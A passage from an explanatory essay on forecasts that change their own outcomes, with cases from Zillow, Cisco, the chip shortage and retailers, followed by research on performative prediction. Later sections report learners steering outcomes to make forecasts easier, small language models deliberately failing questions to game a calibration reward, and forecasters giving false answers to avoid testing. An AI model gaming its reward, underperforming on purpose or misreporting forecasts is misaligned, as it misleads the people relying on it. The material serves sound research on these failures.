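The company's documents give better evidence of a feedback loop that worked through delay. Zillow blamed its low third-quarter revenue on a shortage of capacity to renovate and resell homes. At that quarter's pace, it would have needed more than nine months to sell the homes it bought that quarter, but its forecasts covered three to six months. High forecasts, or high offers on top of them, led to more purchases, which lengthened the queue for renovation and pushed sales beyond the dates the forecasts covered. The investors also allege that Zillow had cut contractors' pay and that many contractors took on less work as a result. The longer wait didn't necessarily lower sale prices, but it exposed Zillow to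 market changes for longer.

Zillow seems mostly to have made ordinary forecasting errors about a housing market that would have slowed down even without the company. The errors were expensive because Zillow bought too many homes.

### Cisco's missing customers

In spring 2001, Cisco Systems, which makes internet routers and switches, took a $2.25 billion charge for parts and stock it no longer expected to use, including parts it had promised to buy.

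According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001), Cisco expected orders to fall in late 1999 while customers prepared for the Year 2000 computer bug. Orders grew instead, supplies ran short, and some customers waited months for their equipment. The company began to stockpile, and its inventories doubled between July 2000 and January 2001. Then sales fell, and in April Cisco (2001) told investors that quarterly revenue would be about 30 percent below the previous quarter's $6.7 billion. In its annual report, Cisco (2001) explained that it had bought parts with long lead times based on demand forecasts before demand suddenly dropped.

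Cisco didn't mention duplicate orders in its explanation, but there is some evidence that customers placed them. Ian Bell, a former manager who left in 1999, before the worst shortages, told the Los Angeles Times that customers sometimes placed the same order two or three times, hoping to avoid a late delivery. In early 2001 Cisco warned investors that customers facing long waits might cancel orders or place the same order through several sales channels. Unlike the shops in the rationing game, which inflate a single order, these customers would have ordered the right amount more than once.

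In *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, Armony and Plambeck (2005) work out how a manufacturer that sells through two distributors would misread duplicate orders. In their model, a customer who finds that both distributors are out of stock places an order with each, takes the first delivery and cancels the other order. Some customers give up waiting and cancel both orders.

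Suppose 100 customers a week each want a router, and half of them order twice. The manufacturer receives 150 orders, and customers later cancel the 50 duplicates. If the manufacturer doesn't know about the duplicates, it wrongly concludes that 150 customers a week want a router and that a third of them leave because they have to wait. It then has two mistaken reasons to build a bigger factory, to serve the extra customers and to stop them from leaving.

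Cancellations also arrive late. If the wait is ten weeks, the first ones come ten weeks after the first duplicate orders, when the order book already contains 500 routers that nobody wants. Until then, a manufacturer will overestimate demand even if it subtracts cancellations from new orders.

Armony and Plambeck prove that a manufacturer unaware of duplicate orders overestimates both demand and the rate of cancellation. In the long run, with stable demand, it builds too much capacity. In the short run it may build too little, perhaps because it expects impatient customers to cancel and shorten the queue. *Invisible duplicate orders impact sales forecasts*, in MHL News, describes one of their examples, in which capacity ends up 20 percent too high.

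They conclude that estimation errors, and not only the downturn, caused Cisco's write-off. The model makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, since a proof about two hypothetical distributors can't show how many of Cisco's orders were duplicates. Plambeck called the model "not very realistic".

Cancelled duplicate orders could explain why Cisco bought so many parts, but not why its revenue fell by about $2 billion in a quarter, because revenue counts only goods that customers took. Cisco's accounts show that its products cost it about 35 cents per dollar of sales in the year to July 2000, so the $2.25 billion of unwanted parts would have supported sales of about $6.4 billion. As a rough check, suppose Cisco had planned for growth of 10 percent a quarter, which is within the 30 to 50 percent a year that it still predicted for its industry in the long term. Two quarters at that rate would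 have brought in about $15.5 billion, which is $6.3 billion more than the roughly $9.2 billion implied by Cisco's April outlook. That difference is close to the sales that the unwanted parts would have supported.

Ordinary optimism about growth is therefore enough to explain the charge. But duplicate orders may have been one reason for that optimism, since they make an order book grow just as real demand does. Separating the two explanations would require each customer's order and cancellation records from Cisco.

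Cisco may also have created some of its demand by lending customers money to buy its equipment. Shareholders alleged in a lawsuit that it had lent to firms that would probably never repay it, a claim Cisco called groundless. Its outstanding loans came to $800 million, less than 4 percent of its sales that year, so they can't account for much of the boom.

Cisco's write-off was less premature than Zillow's. By the end of July, Cisco had used only $49 million of the inventory it had written off. It later reduced the charge by $187 million, mostly because it settled with suppliers for less than expected.

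The company then rebuilt its forecasting to combine statistical analysis of orders and past demand with the judgement of its sales staff, according to its account in INFORMS (2010). Plambeck reports that chip makers such as Intel, faced with the same problem, had instead considered order data useless because they couldn't tell duplicate orders from real demand.

### Chips and shop goods after 2020

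Cisco's order book filled up again during the global chip shortage, and its *2022 Annual Report* (2022) announces record product orders and a record backlog for the year to July 2022. Customers may have needed more equipment than ever, or they may have responded to the wait by ordering a year's needs in advance or ordering twice. The totals can't distinguish these explanations, so a supplier that used them to forecast the following year would face the same risk as in 2000.

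The shortage began partly with a low forecast. In spring 2020 carmakers expected a long slump and cut their chip orders, and chip factories turned to customers in consumer electronics. When car buyers came back sooner than expected, carmakers lacked the chips to build all the cars they could have sold. The forecast was simply wrong until chips ran short, and then it became partly self-fulfilling, like the coat shop's, because carmakers couldn't sell cars they hadn't been able to build. Unlike the coat shop, carmakers could see their waiting lists, so they knew that sales understated demand.

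Many retailers then made the opposite mistake, ordering too much. With ships queuing outside ports in 2021, they placed large orders early. Much of the stock arrived as shoppers were spending less on household goods, and in 2022 chains such as Target cut prices to clear it and cancelled orders.

Retailers made at least two forecasts. The first, that deliveries would be late, was self-fulfilling because it led retailers to order early, which put more goods into ports that were already full. The second, that demand for household goods would last, was an ordinary error, since shoppers would have gone back to restaurants and travel whatever retailers had forecast. Longer delivery times made the second forecast harder to get right because retailers had to make it further ahead.

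### Which failures get reported

The table separates cases in which a forecast changed its own outcome from those in which it was merely wrong.

| Case | Was there a loop? | Sign | Delay | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Making of a Fly*, 2011 | Yes, between two prices, but without a forecast | Positive, b ≈ 1.27 | One day | A seller reset its price, probably by hand |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Possibly, but the forecast was mostly just wrong | Positive while buying, negative while reselling | Three to six months, longer with the renovation queue | Zillow stopped making offers |
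| Cisco, 2001 | Probably, through duplicate orders, but nobody has measured it | Positive for customers expecting a shortage, negative for Cisco | As long as customers waited for deliveries | Customers cut their spending |
| Carmakers' chip orders, 2020–21 | Yes, once chips ran short | Positive | Months | More chip supply |
| Retailers' stock, 2021–22 | For delivery times, but not for shoppers' demand | Positive | Months | Ports cleared and shoppers bought less |

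These cases don't show how often forecasts cause trouble of this kind, because the list includes no firms that used the same methods without failing. Eisen thought it impossible that his lab had stumbled on the only price spiral of its kind, and he may well have been right, but he found it by chance. Estimating how common such spirals are would require a sample of listings where two sellers use automatic pricing, whether or not their prices are unusual.

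The documents also come from parties with a stake in how the losses were explained. Zillow and Cisco were explaining losses to shareholders and pointed to events outside their control, while the investors suing Zillow needed to show that its managers were to blame. Neither side had much reason to look for an unintended feedback loop.

Accounting rules further skew the selection of cases toward forecasts that were too high. A company has to record a charge for goods it can't sell, and the charge attracts reporters, lawyers and researchers. A shop that forecasts too little, sells out and then stocks even less based on those sales records no such charge.

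## Forecasters that gain by changing what they forecast

The companies in these cases may have changed what they were forecasting, but nobody chose a forecast for that purpose. A forecaster that learns from an accuracy score has an incentive to choose forecasts that change the outcome, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others and a forecast can help bring about an easier one.

In the shop example, weekly demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120 units. Suppose the shop now stocks 20 units more than its forecast and scores the forecast against recorded sales.

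| Forecast | Stock | Sales in weak and strong weeks | Average squared error | Customers turned away per week, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 80, 120 | 400 | 0 |
| 90 | 110 | 80, 110 | 250 | 5 |
| 80 | 100 | 80, 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 70 | 90 | 80, 90 | 250 | 15 |
| 60 | 80 | 80, 80 | 400 | 20 |

A forecast of 80 gets the best score because the low stock limits sales in the strong weeks. If software that forecasts average past sales starts at 80, the shop's sales average 90, so the software raises its forecast to 90, then 95, and ends at 100, where the shop turns nobody away. By then its error has doubled. Each refit takes the recorded sales as given, so it ignores how the next forecast will affect the next sales.

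Software that tries out forecasts and keeps those that score well moves the other way, from 100 to 80. In this shop it needs only one week's score, because the forecast affects the same week's sales. If the effect took longer, say because irregular customers stopped coming after a month of empty shelves, the software would normally have to learn from several weeks' results, as reinforcement learning allows.

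A retail chain could also end up at 80 by comparing two software packages. One forecasts average recorded sales, and the other subtracts 10 from that average. The second package's forecast settles at 80, and its squared error in the stores that use it is half that of the first. If the chain keeps the package with the lower error, it will choose the one that leads stores to turn customers away, unless somebody notices that sales in those stores average 90, which is 10 more than the forecast.

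### Why accurate and honest come apart

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is called proper if honest forecasts earn the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Squared error, counted as a penalty, is proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that proper scoring rules no longer ensure honesty when forecasts do affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from making it, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100 percent.

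In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

If the forecast probability of a run is 10, 60 or 90 percent, a run happens with that probability. Near 60 percent the feedback coefficient b is about 1.2, so repeated refitting moves the forecast away from 60 percent until it settles at 10 or 90. These two forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so scoring by accuracy does not favor the one under which the bank probably survives. A forecast that a run is certain has the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, because a run then happens 94.6 percent of the time.

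Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for events with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one if the forecast's influence on the outcome is bounded. The penalty for misreporting must be large relative to the reward for making the outcome more predictable. They also prove that no scoring rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes, as there are for most questions about quantities.

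*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the scoring of forecasts. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and announcing a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast. If the forecaster is scored by squared error, the best announcement is 65 percent. Adding an expected audit penalty of twice the squared distance from 60 percent lowers it to 61 percent. If fixed pay replaces the squared-error score and the penalty stays, the best announcement is exactly 60 percent, because the pay no longer depends on the outcome. But the auditor needs some knowledge of the true chance, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

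One could instead require forecasts to be calibrated, so that, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump. The method chooses each forecast so that a given set of tests would find no pattern in past errors, and afterwards draws at random from the forecasting rules it has used. The 1954 results showed only that a correct forecast exists.

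Requiring calibration would rule out the forecast of 80 in the table, but it would not guarantee a good outcome. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher forecast. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible here, compared with 0.01 for forecasting 0 or 1. In the bank run example, forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are both calibrated.

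### Do learning systems find the gain?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests of whether a learner will change what it forecasts to reduce its later errors. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero, so zero is the best forecast for both. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. Forecasting above 0.5 therefore increases the learner's expected error now but reduces it later.

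With ordinary training, learners passed the test by staying near zero. They often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success was the same, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier forecasts had made their later ones easy, much as the retail chain favoured the package that kept stock low.

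Training on immediate rewards alone was not a complete safeguard either. In another test, one action gave a higher reward in the current round, and the other raised the rewards available in the next round. A standard reinforcement learning method that counted only the current round's reward still chose the second action 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so the rounds with higher rewards mostly came when it was again choosing the action that had caused them, and it attributed the reward to that action.

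As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news service, where population-based training raised accuracy faster and changed readers' interests more.

These learners were tiny, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiments are about models' confidence in their answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) warns that a model rewarded for accurate confidence might give answers that are sure to be wrong, and proposes rewarding correct answers as well. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this happens. When they rewarded Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from 2024, only for well-calibrated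 confidence, its accuracy on easy mathematics questions was 0.03 percent, compared with 95 percent when they rewarded only correctness. The model could end up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, which gets a perfect calibration score.

A milder version appeared when the reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus twice the squared error in the stated confidence. Under this rule, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate failure. On one question set, accuracy fell from 63 to 53 percent for easy questions and from 21 to 10 percent for hard ones. Subtracting the squared error only once raises the expected reward for an honest attempt to 0.09, and accuracy returned to about its earlier level. Results for Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model from 2026, largely agreed. These models made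 their own answers predictable, but they had no chance to change anything outside the test.

### Sales if we stock 120

A shop can't predict its sales without knowing how much it will stock. If it stocks 20 units more than its forecast, only a forecast of 100 average sales comes true. If it stocks exactly its forecast, any forecast of 80 or less comes true. Under some stocking rules, no forecast is correct. Suppose a manager tries to revive slow products by stocking 120 units when the forecast is below 90, and 80 units otherwise. Any forecast below 90 then leads to average sales of 100, and any forecast of 90 or more leads to average sales of 80.

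The answer to "How much will we sell if we stock 120?" is 100 under all these rules, and for a stock of 80 it is 80. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when such a conditional forecast is safe from its own influence. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the condition it names. If the pricing department also uses the forecast to set prices, the question must include the price, as in "How much will we sell if we stock 120 and charge $4?" The shop must also avoid estimating the answer from weeks when it stocked 120 because a festival was coming.

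Even when the question is well posed, a forecaster can sometimes score better by giving a false answer. Suppose the shop earns $5 on each unit sold and loses $1 on each left over. Stocking 120 earns $480 a week on average, and stocking 80 earns $400. If the forecasting software reports the true averages, the shop stocks 120 and the software's average squared error is 400. If it instead forecasts average sales of only 82 at a stock of 120, the shop expects to earn $372 from that choice and stocks 80. The software's forecast for 80 is then perfect, and the shop never tests the false one. Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem with traffic, where a forecaster predicts a terrible jam on a road that is hard to predict so that drivers take one that is easier to predict. They prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

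They offer two ways out:

- Pay the forecaster a share of the profit, plus an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh the gap between the best choice and the next best, here $80. The shop has to know a lower limit for that gap and be able to put a price on everything it cares about, including customers who leave for good.
- Subtract from the score the error that even a perfect forecaster would make, which is 400 at a stock of 120 and zero at 80. Honest forecasts then score equally well at both levels. The shop needs repeated weeks to estimate the unavoidable error. It also has to choose each level at random now and then, because otherwise a false forecast for the level it never stocks still costs nothing.

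*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has forecasters compete instead. Each forecaster is scored on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so an outcome that is easy to predict gives none of them an advantage. The shop acts on the most favourable forecast it receives for each choice. If one forecaster falsely predicts 82 for a stock of 120 and another honestly predicts 100, the shop stocks 120 and the honest forecaster's squared error is lower by 324. The basic proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and choose their forecasts separately. Two copies of one model that always gave the same answer would tie whether they lied or not.

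### Did the model cause the change?

These remedies matter only if the forecast affects the data, which a firm may not know. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment for models that sort cases into classes. During the experiment, the system assigns classes by a fixed pattern instead of using the model, and periodically reverses the pattern. If a kind of case keeps becoming more common after one label and not after the other, the labels are probably the cause. A retailer could raise the forecast in half its stores and swap the halves every month. A general rise in sales would affect both halves, so the retailer wouldn't mistake it for feedback, as a firm can when it estimates b from two retrainings.

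The method nearly always detected the feedback that the researchers had added to data on water quality and loans, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed on credit card data, where only 0.17 percent of cases were fraudulent. Across the experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs without feedback. Nobody has yet shown that it works where the feedback is real, and using it requires making some deliberately wrong predictions.

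Ordinary monitoring for rising errors missed the feedback in every simulation, because the feedback did not make the model less accurate. Once a loop has settled, as in the coat shop, there is also no drift left to detect.

### When many firms use the same forecaster

A forecaster's influence grows with the number of firms that act on its forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses the term "performative power" for a firm's ability to steer people through its predictions. A supplier of forecasting software could acquire some of this power even if each of its customers is small.

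Shared errors also hurt suppliers, who now benefit because different shops' errors partly cancel when their orders are added together. Suppose 100 shops each order with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 bags. If the errors are independent, the total order has a standard deviation of 100 bags. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two shops' errors, it rises to about 330 bags, and with identical errors it rises to 1,000. Random swings also partly cancel when Bray and Mendelson combine firms into industries, and they would cancel much less if firms' errors were correlated.

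The earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI forecasters make similar errors. Models from two companies overreacted to the same typhoon warning, but copies of one model in the Beer Game ordered differently from run to run. Random differences between copies average out over many shops, but a shared tendency to overreact does not, so the typhoon result is more worrying for a supplier. Neither experiment measured forecast errors across real firms.

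The way firms choose forecasters could make them more alike. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many questions in a test may depend on one event, such as the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster that assumes one candidate will win is then more likely to come first than one that averages over both results. It is unclear whether current models do this. But if shops chose software after one warm winter, they might all pick a package that had assumed warmth, and they would share its mistake the next year. Testing over several separate periods reduces the problem.

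Sharing a forecaster can also help. In the earlier example of five firms that each move the outcome by −0.3, no firm can see from its own influence why forecasts keep swinging. A single supplier that forecasts for all five would face the full coefficient of −1.5 and could measure and correct for it.

### What applies to AI agents

Oesterheld et al. and Hudson both write with "oracle AI" in mind, a proposal to make powerful systems safer by letting them only answer questions. Their theorems show that this restriction does not by itself make a system safe. The theorems apply to a system that chooses its forecasts to maximise an accuracy score, and leave open whether training produces such a system. Hudson suggests that a model could learn to search for the best-scoring forecast, or that competition could select models that happen to steer outcomes. A model trained only on historical data might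 also behave differently once it is in use and its forecasts have influence.

The experiments show only that selection can reward steering in very small learners and that small language models will sacrifice correct answers for a better confidence score. The expectation that a purchasing agent would keep shelves half empty to make sales easier to predict rests only on analogy. The agents that Long and colleagues trained had no such incentive, because they were rewarded for lowering costs.

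Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by putting a current language model in charge of the shop with demand of 80 or 120, training it on the accuracy of its sales forecasts, and seeing whether it ends up stocking 120 units or 100.
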